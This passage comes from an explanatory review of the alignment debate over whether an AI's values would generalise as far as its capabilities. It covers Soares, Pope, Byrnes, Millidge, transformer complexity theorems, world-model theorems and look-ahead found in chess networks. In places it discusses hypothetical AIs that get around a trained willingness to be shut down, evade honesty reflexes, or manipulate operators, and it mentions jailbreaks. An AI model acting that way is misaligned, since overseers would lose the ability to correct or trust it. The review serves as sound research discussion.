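The Goodfire researcher also argued that training itself may favour other values over the intended ones. Almost any training makes a model more capable, even when it goes wrong. If developers mean to teach a model weather records but load the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it still learns a lot. Teaching values requires much more precision. An AI with humanlike empathy might spend effort wondering whether it should be solving ten million calculus problems in a row, and so score worse than an AI with a stranger aim that just solves them. This example is speculative, since an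 AI that cares about people might solve the problems diligently because people need the answers. A more plausible example is that raters who prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones will get an agreeable model.

Soares said in advance that he wouldn't count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against him, because he expects AIs to improve on such measures before the turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that pass certain levels of ability without a turn, though he could only say he hoped to recognise these levels when he saw them. He admitted that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late. For now, then, the case for his prediction depends heavily on his one precedent, though the prediction could still be right.

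### Natural selection as a precedent

Soares cites human evolution as a precedent. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and both spread their genes, although they couldn't reason about genes. Humans can, but they rarely eat or have sex for that reason, and they have invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing. Natural selection had produced animals that behaved as if they wanted to reproduce, but this behaviour no longer reliably led to reproduction once the animals were intelligent enough to invent new options.

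Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, replied in 2023 that humanity's sudden rise had a cause that AI training lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and evolution passes on only its genes, which change slightly in each generation. Once humans could teach their children, some of what they learned survived. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in twenty years. Even if culture kept only one part in 10,000 of this learning, it would advance more than 100,000 times as fast as the genes.

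On this account, the jump came from a vast amount of learning that earlier animals had thrown away. AI developers don't waste computing power like this, because they put most of it into training one large model. Each leading model also uses several times as much as the one before, so perfectly reusing the earlier computation would add comparatively little. Pope compares repeating evolution's mistake to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. He says a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process, give it rewards that make no reference to human values, let it learn billions of times faster than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised.

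Pope also disputes the lesson about goals. He regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs of similar brains on different data. A modern person who loves ice cream grew up with it, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Comparing that person with an ancient human therefore doesn't show how a single trained AI would behave in unfamiliar surroundings.

Pope's argument is strong against a sudden jump, but Krakovna and colleagues treat the jump as optional. His argument gives less reason to think that training would give an AI the intended goals. On that point he relies more on experience with current methods. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, training a model on human ratings should still work after developers find a better ratio of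 data to model size. He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. One reader objected that the techniques were weak and the advances small. A larger change might break the techniques, and harder alignment problems might need techniques that break more easily.

Much depends on where an AI's later abilities come from. In Soares's paraphrase, the researcher Vivek Hebbar objected that every training step can teach an AI a little about what people value as well as how to achieve it. Soares answered that many of the gains will come from outside training, as people get much of their ability from textbooks rather than genes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an AI might make such gains by writing notes to itself, searching for prompts that make it work better, or gaining a memory in which its knowledge builds up. Pope also worried about an AI that seeks out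 new training data, which he considered riskier than AI research on better architectures. He thought the risk manageable because developers could experiment with such systems and because he expected an AI to need fresh data from each new domain.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks Pope has explained only part of human progress. People pass on ideas, as Pope says, but they also reject the ideas that don't make sense and build on the rest. Mathematicians who spend a month in a locked building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes attributes this to discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice. In his view, counting an AI's new experiments would therefore be a poor way to judge how far it had gone beyond human knowledge.

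He replaces evolution with Ev, an imaginary demigod who designs human brains 100,000 years ago. Ev wants people to spread their genes. She gives them a learning algorithm and innate drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an aversion to pain, and tests them in Africa, where they behave as she hoped. She leaves, and returns in 2025 to find people eating ice cream, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes on screens. Their drives are the same, but they have invented more direct ways to satisfy them. They never explicitly wanted to spread their genes, and this matters much more now that they can remake their surroundings.

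People dispute whether Ev should be disappointed. Byrnes summarises Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace as pointing out that humans are far from extinct and that most still want children. He answers that Ev is fictional, so anyone can choose what she wanted. If future people replace their DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or horrified. This is a problem for the whole precedent, because natural selection had no intentions for people to satisfy or betray. Byrnes relies only on the weaker claim that Ev would be surprised, and that an AI's programmers might be surprised in the same way. This is fairly convincing for an AI that spends a long time inventing things unsupervised, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a system that answers questions under close supervision.

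### Whether values are easier to learn than skills

Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argued that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. He started from a conjecture, in a paper on training language models with human feedback, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it scores. A reward model is often a small addition to a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and developers put relatively little effort into training it. Language models also seem to judge ethical questions about as well as people do. Millidge found this unsurprising, because people write about their values all the time and a model that learns to predict their writing also learns their values.

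Other evidence comes from people. Millidge says they rarely fail because they mistake a bad outcome for a good one, and much more often because they can't achieve the good one. Young children know very well what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they are good at getting it. In his summary of this position, Byrnes says he is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

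The comparison with children doesn't give Millidge's argument enough support. A child who knows that she wants sweets doesn't therefore want what her parents want. The example shows that an agent can apply its own values to new situations, but Soares expects a dangerous AI to do that with values nobody intended. Similarly, an AI that learns about human values from text can predict what people would approve of without caring about it. Soares had already granted that language models could answer moral questions well.

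Millidge's evidence is more relevant if developers use the AI's judgement to control what it does, for instance by having a reward model score its plans. He also cites results in the theory of computation which suggest that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. But a proof checker applies an exact standard and requires no knowledge of the world. To judge a plan, a reward model has to predict its effects, which can require as much skill as making the plan. A reward model that reliably gives plagues low scores would still approve the DNA sequence of a pathogen that could cause one if it couldn't recognise the sequence.

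Millidge suggests that an AI can be conservative and assume that anything it is unsure about is bad. Capabilities have no such easy fallback, because an AI has to get many uncertain things right to reach a particular result. The conservative rule should prevent many disasters, but it would also make the AI reject most of the unfamiliar ideas that people want from a researcher.

He acknowledges some of the gaps. A powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find outputs that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. He doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of a system that acts without planning, and he considers the choice of values unresolved. His essay makes a good case that advanced AIs will understand what people want, but gives less reason to think that this understanding will decide what they do.

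### How much the AI does without supervision

Byrnes thinks the two sides partly have different systems in mind. An optimist might imagine an AI that already wants to be helpful and applies this wish to each new problem, asking people when it is unsure. A pessimist asks whether the wish would survive if the AI worked alone for a long time, repeatedly producing ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them. Each round could give it new concepts and options that its developers never trained it on.

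People could stay involved in every round and give feedback on each discovery. Byrnes is happy with this but doubts it will last. He believed the public models of the time had very little of this ability to accumulate ideas, so people had to supply the judgement. He also thinks relying on people in this way rules out some plans for automated alignment research. AI tools might make researchers 50% more productive, but he expects a tenfold gain only from AIs that can run the whole process themselves, which are the AIs the research is supposed to make safe.

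An AI could instead run the process on its own but apply it only to its assigned problem, such as designing a protein. The danger is that it would also find new ways of satisfying its own drives, as people did with video games. Soares expects this because he thinks research at this level leads an AI to reflect on its goals. Byrnes is undecided and wants to know more about how such an AI would work and how it got its abilities.

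Developers could also try to do better than Ev by directly giving the AI the goal they want and using tools that show them what it is thinking. Byrnes says only that such plans aren't certain to cause human extinction. The goal would have to survive repeated rounds of new ideas without correction, and nobody has seen this happen. Byrnes leans towards pessimism, "although who knows".

One commenter was more hopeful because developers give an AI far more detail about what they want than Ev gave people, and because progress seemed gradual enough for developers to find what one model lacked and add it to the next. Byrnes replied that this describes improvements people make to AIs. Human brains have barely changed since Ev's time, but people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An AI that learned by itself in this way could also change a great deal after its developers had finished testing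 it. Gradual progress would still help if this ability arrived in weak forms first, since developers could then watch how a model's aims changed over a day before letting it run for a year.

### What each view of planning implies

Suppose an AI's competence consists only of a huge number of learned reflexes. Its habits of fixing faulty code and admitting mistakes both come from training on situations that called for them. In a sufficiently strange situation it has neither habit, so it is more likely to flounder than to pursue a bad aim skilfully. Soares attributes to Hubinger the related idea that, with current methods, it is hard to separate a system's values from its capabilities and training. Soares sees no reason for them to remain linked after a sharp left turn.

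An AI's reflexes for competence and honesty fail together only if the training data for both covers the same situations. For example, training might make an AI competent in 90 out of 100 kinds of situation, and honest in 60 of those 90. The AI would have neither reflex in ten kinds. In another thirty, a third of those it can handle, it would be competent but have no trained habit of honesty. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, suggest that such gaps exist, because a jailbroken model usually remains competent.

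Dispositions could also generalise further than skills. A reflex-like policy can be a compact rule, like the driver's rule for reading turns from a binary number, and "tell the operators what you did" is a simpler rule than most of engineering. So this view of competence doesn't predict which will generalise further. It does give developers some reason for hope, because they can look for gaps in what the AI has learned and fill them with more data, and the AI has no internal planner searching for ways to exploit those gaps.

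The argument is different for a general planner, which uses a world model *M* to predict the outcome *M*(*a*) of each plan *a*, and chooses the plan with the highest score *U*(*M*(*a*)). In a new domain, failed predictions correct *M*. Nothing similar corrects *U*, and training tested it only on the outcomes that came up. A wrong *U* that agrees with the right one on all those outcomes would have produced the same behaviour in training.

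Searching also makes errors in *U* more harmful. Suppose there are a thousand possible plans in the new domain, and *U* wrongly rates ten bad ones above all the others. A random choice would be one of the ten 1% of the time, but a planner that considers all thousand would choose one of them every time. If it considered only a random hundred, it would miss all ten about a third of the time. A stronger search is therefore more likely to find the plans that *U* overrates. This is the best support that any view of planning gives to the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

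But the argument assumes that *U* is separate from *M*, which might be wrong. The score could depend on a concept in the world model, such as what the operators would think of the plan if they understood it. The score would then become more accurate as the AI learned more about people. One commenter on Byrnes's review argued that evolution had to tie human drives to crude signals like sweetness because genes can't specify much, whereas an AI's goals could refer to concepts. Millidge's claim that models learn human values from text would then matter a great deal. However, the world model will also contain similar concepts, such as what the operators would think after the AI had persuaded them. If the AI never gets a chance to manipulate anyone in training, both concepts earn the same score.

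The derivation also needs a goal that applies in the new domain, and a chess program has no goal outside chess. A planner for alignment research would need a broader goal than that if its job included predicting how other AIs would behave in the world.

Many real systems might be planners steered by learned habits, as people are. The Goodfire researcher points out that evolution gave people a surge of adrenaline for encounters with tigers, and that they now get it during mathematics exams. Students try to calm themselves because the surge interferes with something they want. Evolution also gave people a desire for sex, which contraception now often separates from reproduction. Few people try to correct this, because sex is one of the things they want.

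Training an AI to be honest could make honesty one of the things it plans for, in which case its planning will help it stay honest in new domains. Training could instead produce a reflex that interrupts plans made for some other purpose, which gives a capable planner a reason to find plans that don't trigger the reflex. Soares expects AIs to get around a trained willingness to be shut down in this way.

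The planner wouldn't necessarily succeed. Its habits also influence which plans it thinks of, so it might never consider a dishonest one. To work around a habit, it would have to encounter the habit as an obstacle, keep pursuing the same purpose afterwards and have time to try something else. An AI that stops after a few minutes and remembers nothing has little opportunity to do this, while one that works for months and keeps notes has much more, even if it plans no better at any given moment. Developers who tested the longer-running AI for an afternoon could find all its habits intact without learning whether they would last.

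## What theorems say about reflexes, serial steps and world models, 2023–2026

The same network can do more if it runs for longer and records intermediate results. Theorists have made part of this precise for language models by proving limits on what a network can compute in one forward pass and working out how far written steps loosen those limits. Theorists have also proved that an agent that reliably reaches varied long-term goals must have learned how its environment behaves, even if it has no component recognisable as a model.

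### The depth of a single pass

A transformer, the type of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the input tokens in parallel, using the previous layer's results. A longer input gives each layer more work but adds no layers, so it doesn't allow a longer chain of calculations that each depend on the one before.

Theorists describe such computations as circuits, which are loop-free arrangements of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs whether at least *k* of them are 1 or, in a second type, whether at most *k* are. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with the same depth for every input length *n* and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

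Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in uniform TC⁰ if its internal numbers have a precision of order log *n* bits, where *n* is the input length. "Uniform" means that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond what is practical.

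A cup game shows what fits in the class and what probably doesn't. A pea starts under one of two cups, and the input lists 100 moves, each swapping the cups or leaving them alone. The pea ends up under the other cup if the number of swaps is odd. For each odd number *k* up to 99, one threshold gate can check for at least *k* swaps and another for at most *k*. A second layer of gates combines each pair to detect exactly *k* swaps, and a final gate checks whether any gate in that layer is on. This circuit has 151 gates and a depth of three. A circuit for a million moves needs more gates but can have the same depth.

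With five cups and swaps between any two of them, counting no longer works, because the order matters. If the pea starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 moves it to cup 3, but the reverse order moves it to cup 2. A finite automaton can follow the pea. It has a fixed number of states and updates its state with each symbol it reads. Simulating automata is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, and five cups are enough to make it that hard. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can track the pea without error in one pass for lists of swaps of every length.

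Merrill and Sabharwal give other problems that, on similar assumptions, one pass can't solve in general. These problems include solving systems of linear equations and AI planning, in the technical sense of finding a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

### Writing the steps down

A language model can get around the limit in the five-cup game by writing the pea's position after every move. Suppose the pea starts under cup 2 and the moves are 2–5, 1–3 and 4–5. On the first pass, the model combines the starting position with the first move and writes 5. On the second, it writes 5 again because the move doesn't affect the pea. On the third, it writes 4. Each pass can be shallow because it only has to look up one entry in a table of fifty (five positions times ten possible swaps). The passes must run in order, one per move, because each starts from the position the last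 one wrote.

The model also has to find the right move each time by matching the number of positions it has written to a move's number in the list. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer can make such matches exactly. They used this to prove that *t* written steps are enough to simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Conversely, a computer with working memory of order *t* + log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, can reproduce anything a transformer does in *t* written steps.

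| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory of order log *n* |
| About *n* | All finite automata, including the five-cup game, but nothing that needs working memory larger than order *n* |
| About *n*² | Also whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
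| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P, the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n* |

The results about what written steps add assume slightly idealised attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and a small change to how the transformer rescales numbers between layers. The limits hold without these assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, and they expect the last row to be impractical for a large model because it can require a huge number of passes. The theorems also cover only what some choice of weights could do, and gradient descent may not find those weights. Even the last row doesn't make all planning feasible, since most theorists believe the general planning problem lies outside P.

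*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that this account still holds. Nearly all known results for transformers without written steps place them inside TC⁰, while transformers with no limit on written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

### How much a large network can still do in one pass

These limits apply as *n* grows, and they may matter little at practical sizes. In the five-cup game, a network can combine moves 1 and 2 into a single shuffle while it combines moves 3 and 4, and so on. There are only 120 ways to rearrange five cups, so each combination is a lookup in a table of 14,400 entries. Ten rounds reduce 1,024 moves to one shuffle, and thirty would reduce about a billion. A transformer with a few dozen layers could in principle handle any list it is likely to be given. It would still fail on long enough lists, because each doubling in length needs another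 round.

Not every problem has such a shortcut. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues about inherently serial problems. A transformer with few layers can solve them if it writes out steps, but otherwise it needs a number of layers proportional to the number of steps, so a hundred-layer network can do about a hundred steps in one pass, up to a constant factor. No one knows how many of the steps in alignment research or engineering are serial in this sense, and the theorems can't be used to find out.

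A network limited to a few serial steps can still compare many options, because a shallow circuit can score them side by side and pick the best. One pass therefore has room for some explicit search. If each position in a game allows thirty moves, a network could evaluate all thirty results at once. Looking six moves ahead gives 729 million sequences, so the network would have to discard most of them early, perhaps using learned judgement about which moves are promising. This partly supports Millidge's guess that search is harder within one forward pass than across several. The limit on serial steps also means that a chain of reasoning longer than the layers allow has to pass through the written text, although the theorems don't require that text to be readable by people.

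### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Ngo hoped for an AI that understood the world well without being much of an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a result in the opposite direction, that being a general agent requires understanding the world.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. Every state can be reached from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent is a deterministic policy, so it always picks the same action given the same history and goal.

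A goal can be to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a series of repairs or to find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate *δ* up to depth *n* if its chance of achieving each goal of that depth or less is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible policy's chance. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible chance is 50%, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

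Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For any *n* above 1, someone who knows only the agent's policy can calculate an estimate *P̂* with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

If *P* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11, 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. More frequent failure raises this bound, but longer goals lower it. With *δ* at 0.9, the bound at depth 1,001 is still below 0.07. A full set of these estimates is a world model, since anyone who has it can simulate the environment. The agent may know less about rare events, because the error can be large compared with a very small *P*.

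In the proof, a tester offers the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and the tester gives a robot a choice of two goals. Over ten pushes, the door must open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times, and the robot's first action commits it to one goal. There is a 65% chance of more than six openings but only a 38% chance of more than seven, so an ideal robot bets on "more than *r*" up to *r* = 6 and switches at 7. From the switch, the tester can infer that the door opens on between about 65% and 74% of pushes. More pushes narrow this range, but an imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which widens it.

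Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agent learned to reach deeper goals. At least in this small case, an agent whose performance is quite uneven across goals can still reveal an accurate model.

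The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If either of two buttons might turn on a light at the next step, the agent only needs to know which is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at all goals of this kind even though no useful bound on any transition probability can be derived from its policy.

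This exemption is some comfort to people who want useful AI without world knowledge, but it is very narrow, because "immediate" means the very next step. Ngo's imagined AI scientist, which runs experiments for hours or days and then loses track, pursues goals with many steps. Limiting an AI to a short time span therefore doesn't exempt it from the theorem unless the span is a single action.

### Extensions and objections in 2026

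The original proof covers only deterministic agents that see everything, which excludes language models that choose their words partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that act at random or see only part of their surroundings, provided *δ* is below ½. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet gets at least half the best possible result, yet its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough, and that for deterministic agents the error then shrinks faster, at a rate of log *n*/*n*.

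Another extension, *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), requires only a low average shortfall across the bets, instead of good performance on every goal. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because part of the error bound doesn't shrink as goals get longer. If the agent's average shortfall is 5%, the bound on its average error never falls below 0.05. Nayebi also proved that agents with partial information need memory that distinguishes the histories their tasks require them to treat differently. But no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

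Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to assuming one failure rate for all goals. They proved that if an imperfect deterministic policy uses only the current state and the goal, then for any *δ* below 1, the policy's failure rate exceeds *δ* on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if an agent does a step 99% as well as possible and a goal requires 69 such steps, it succeeds less than half as often as an ideal agent. The original bound still holds at any depth where the agent meets the bound's condition, and the tester may not need the goal that the agent fails. But the objection undermines the idea of extracting an ever more accurate model from an imperfect agent by considering ever longer goals.

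Lu and colleagues propose testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For a transition that passes, their bound is

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*).

With *P* at 0.7, *δ* at 0.1 and a depth of only 10, this gives 0.08, compared with 0.23 from the original bound. An agent completing a task on a website may need an exact model of the login page even if its model of pages it never visits is completely wrong. Lu and colleagues showed that, for transitions that fail the test, any model built from the agent's behaviour must differ noticeably from the real environment.

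However, their algorithm takes the true value of *P* as an input, so it can only check whether an agent understands something that the tester already understands. Richens and colleagues suggested that people could extract a model from an AI that knows more than they do and use it to check whether plans are safe. The method Richens and colleagues propose doesn't need the true value, but it does need the agent to be reliable, and people may not be able to judge that in an environment they don't understand. It also needs a lot of questions. The 20-state environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, so asking 50 questions about each would take 100,000 questions.

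### Containing a model without searching it

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. So although search needs a world model, the theorem doesn't show that hard tasks require search. The table of routes and the compact rule both contain the road map in the theorem's sense, because someone could draw the map from the routes either one gives for all 1,024 destinations, but neither compares routes.

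The goals in the proof don't require much planning either. Cifuentes points out that an agent can place its bet and then wander at random, because with no time limit it will eventually return to the door often enough. It only has to calculate which bet is more likely to win, and a learned table could supply that answer too. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the extended theorem false.

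*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates the information a system has from the computation it performs. The world-model theorem concerns information, and the results on forward passes concern computation. A reflex-like policy could meet the theorem's conditions without running a search if training had already done enough of the computation. But if a new goal needs a longer chain of inferences than the network has layers for, and training found no shortcut, the network must write out intermediate steps to succeed, even if it knows the environment. These results make it harder to argue that a useful system could avoid understanding the world, but they don't weaken the argument that it could avoid searching.

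An accurate world model matters for safety even if the agent never plans with it, because a person who extracted it could attach a planner to it. Richens and colleagues note that a world model is enough to work out good policies for any well-defined objective.

The tester also has to know which goal the agent is pursuing. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its world model from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many combinations fit the same behaviour. A robot that never tries a door might believe the door is stuck or might not want to go through. So the theorem is least useful for an AI whose developers aren't sure of its goal, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

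The theorem covers new goals in an unchanged environment, but adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, summarised in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can cope with a wide enough range of changes. An agent that predicts storms from a barometer can plan well without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody tampers with the barometer. An AI could therefore pass every test on new goals and still fail when its environment changes.

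Both environments are also much simpler than the real world. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent can always get back to any earlier state, which lets it repeat its bets. An agent can't do this with a pivotal act or a catastrophe, so the theorem doesn't show how accurate a model an AI would need to bring one about on the first attempt.

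## Planning found inside game-playing networks, 2019–2025

Researchers can prove that a network has the capacity for some search, but they have to examine the trained network to find out whether it learned to search. Games are the best setting for this because the designers know whether they built search into the program. The rules are also exact, researchers can generate as many new positions as they need, and a conventional search program can find a good move in nearly all of them. If a network without built-in search represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one, it must have learned to do so in training.

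### Chess with the search switched off

AlphaZero combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, a search method that its designers programmed. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win. The search starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. The network estimates who will win from there, and the program uses this estimate to update the scores of the moves that led there. After repeating this a few hundred times, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The network also trains on the search results, which improves its initial estimates.

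In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a network could play without such a search. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish had a twentieth of a second for each move, so its 15.3 billion estimates would have taken about 24 years to make one after another. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict these estimates.

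The program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about thirty times, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It compares moves but never works out what might happen after them. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, which is closer to a pure reflex. It solved 66% of a set of chess puzzles, while a network of the same size that scored every move solved 83%. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides about thirty moves to score but only one preferred move.

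The large network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation can't explain that rating, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues also had programs play each other, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design.

| Program | How it picks a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
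|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | Takes the most probable move | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, win estimates only | Scores the position after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 rounds of tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| The 270-million-weight network | Scores each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, win estimates only | Scores the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
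| Leela with search | 400 rounds of tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | Searches for a twentieth of a second per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

On the usual rating scale, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Search adds more than 400 points to the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela, and the large network is about 400 points behind the engine that supplied its training data. On puzzles, the network nearly matches AlphaZero with full search, but a chess master who looked at its games found occasional tactical mistakes. Other programs may exploit these more than people do, which could be one reason its Lichess rating against programs was only 2299. Because ratings depend so much on the opponents, the tournament can't settle whether AlphaZero would play at International Master level without search,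 as one of Hubinger's coauthors had guessed.

The network also has trouble finishing games it has almost won. A smaller version once gave the top score to both a forced checkmate in three moves and one in five, and it played the slower one. Such a network has no record of its earlier moves, so on its next turn it may switch to another winning line, and it sometimes ends up with a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose among the five best moves when all of them looked more than 99% certain to win, so the grandmaster-level play includes a little help from a program that searches.

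The training data also came entirely from search. Stockfish compared continuations in hundreds of millions of positions, and the network learned to approximate the results, which makes it a clear case of amortised optimisation. Leela's network likewise learned from tree searches. Strong play of this kind supports the case for reflex-like systems only where such a teacher exists, and no existing engine can supply billions of correct answers about alignment research. Ruoss and colleagues also think a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than its teacher.

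### Future moves inside Leela

A network that plays without a tree search might still look ahead within a forward pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such look-ahead in the part of Leela that gives each legal move a probability. They studied this network without the tree search. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it handles each of the board's 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so researchers can examine what it stores for each square.

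They wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would get wrong, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved but a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4, the third move counting both players. If Leela looks ahead, something about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

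Jenner and colleagues mainly used activation patching. A network's activations are the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output. Researchers run the network on two slightly different inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see how much the output changes. Jenner's team made the second input by changing one detail of the position, such as removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose changes that affected Leela's output a lot but barely affected the smaller network's, to isolate whatever Leela was doing that the smaller network couldn't.

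Copying the tenth-layer activations for the square the third move would go to had a large effect, on average enough to lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller for most other squares. Even the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle would, on average, have lowered a probability of 50% only to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information moves between squares, which happens through transformer components called attention heads. One head in the twelfth layer often carried it from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The researchers cut this connection by setting a single number to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced Leela's confidence in the right first move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%.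 Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, linking a square to those a rook or a knight could reach from it. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information about the square where a rook would land on the third move, or did the same with other pieces, Leela's confidence fell by a similar amount in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

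The other method was to train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from a network's activations. Given the first move and Leela's activations for the current position, the probe predicted the square of the third move correctly 92% of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching experiments are still needed to show that Leela uses this information about the third move.

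Leela meets the test for latent planning that Hanna and Ameisen proposed for language models, because its representation of a later move helps cause its present one. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela searches, which would mean comparing several lines of play. They had selected hard puzzles with one clearly best line, and they expected Leela to play many other positions by rules of thumb. In 83% of their puzzles, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%. Leela's designers built no search into the network, but they trained this version to imitate the results of tree searches by an earlier version.

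Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves share a square and found that the look-ahead varies a lot between types. The head in the twelfth layer matters most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the next move goes elsewhere. It matters more if the line ends in checkmate, and a different head is more active in longer lines that don't. In puzzles where all three moves go to different squares, no single head had much effect. A probe detected some trace of the seventh move, the player's own fourth, but with low accuracy.

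Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves, each with its own follow-up. Disrupting the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is closer to search, because Leela seems to represent both lines at once and compare them.

Even so, Cruz could not tell whether this was real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A player who has memorised a common checkmate will notice both of its key squares at once, without imagining the moves in order. The differences between puzzle types fit the pattern-matching explanation quite well. But the head in the twelfth layer responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at the start of a line of play or two moves into it, which suggests something more general than a store of known checkmates. Leela may have a large set of patterns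 that each cover a few moves and can be chained together. That would be an efficient way to look ahead, but it might fail in positions that match none of the patterns.

### Sokoban agents with no planner

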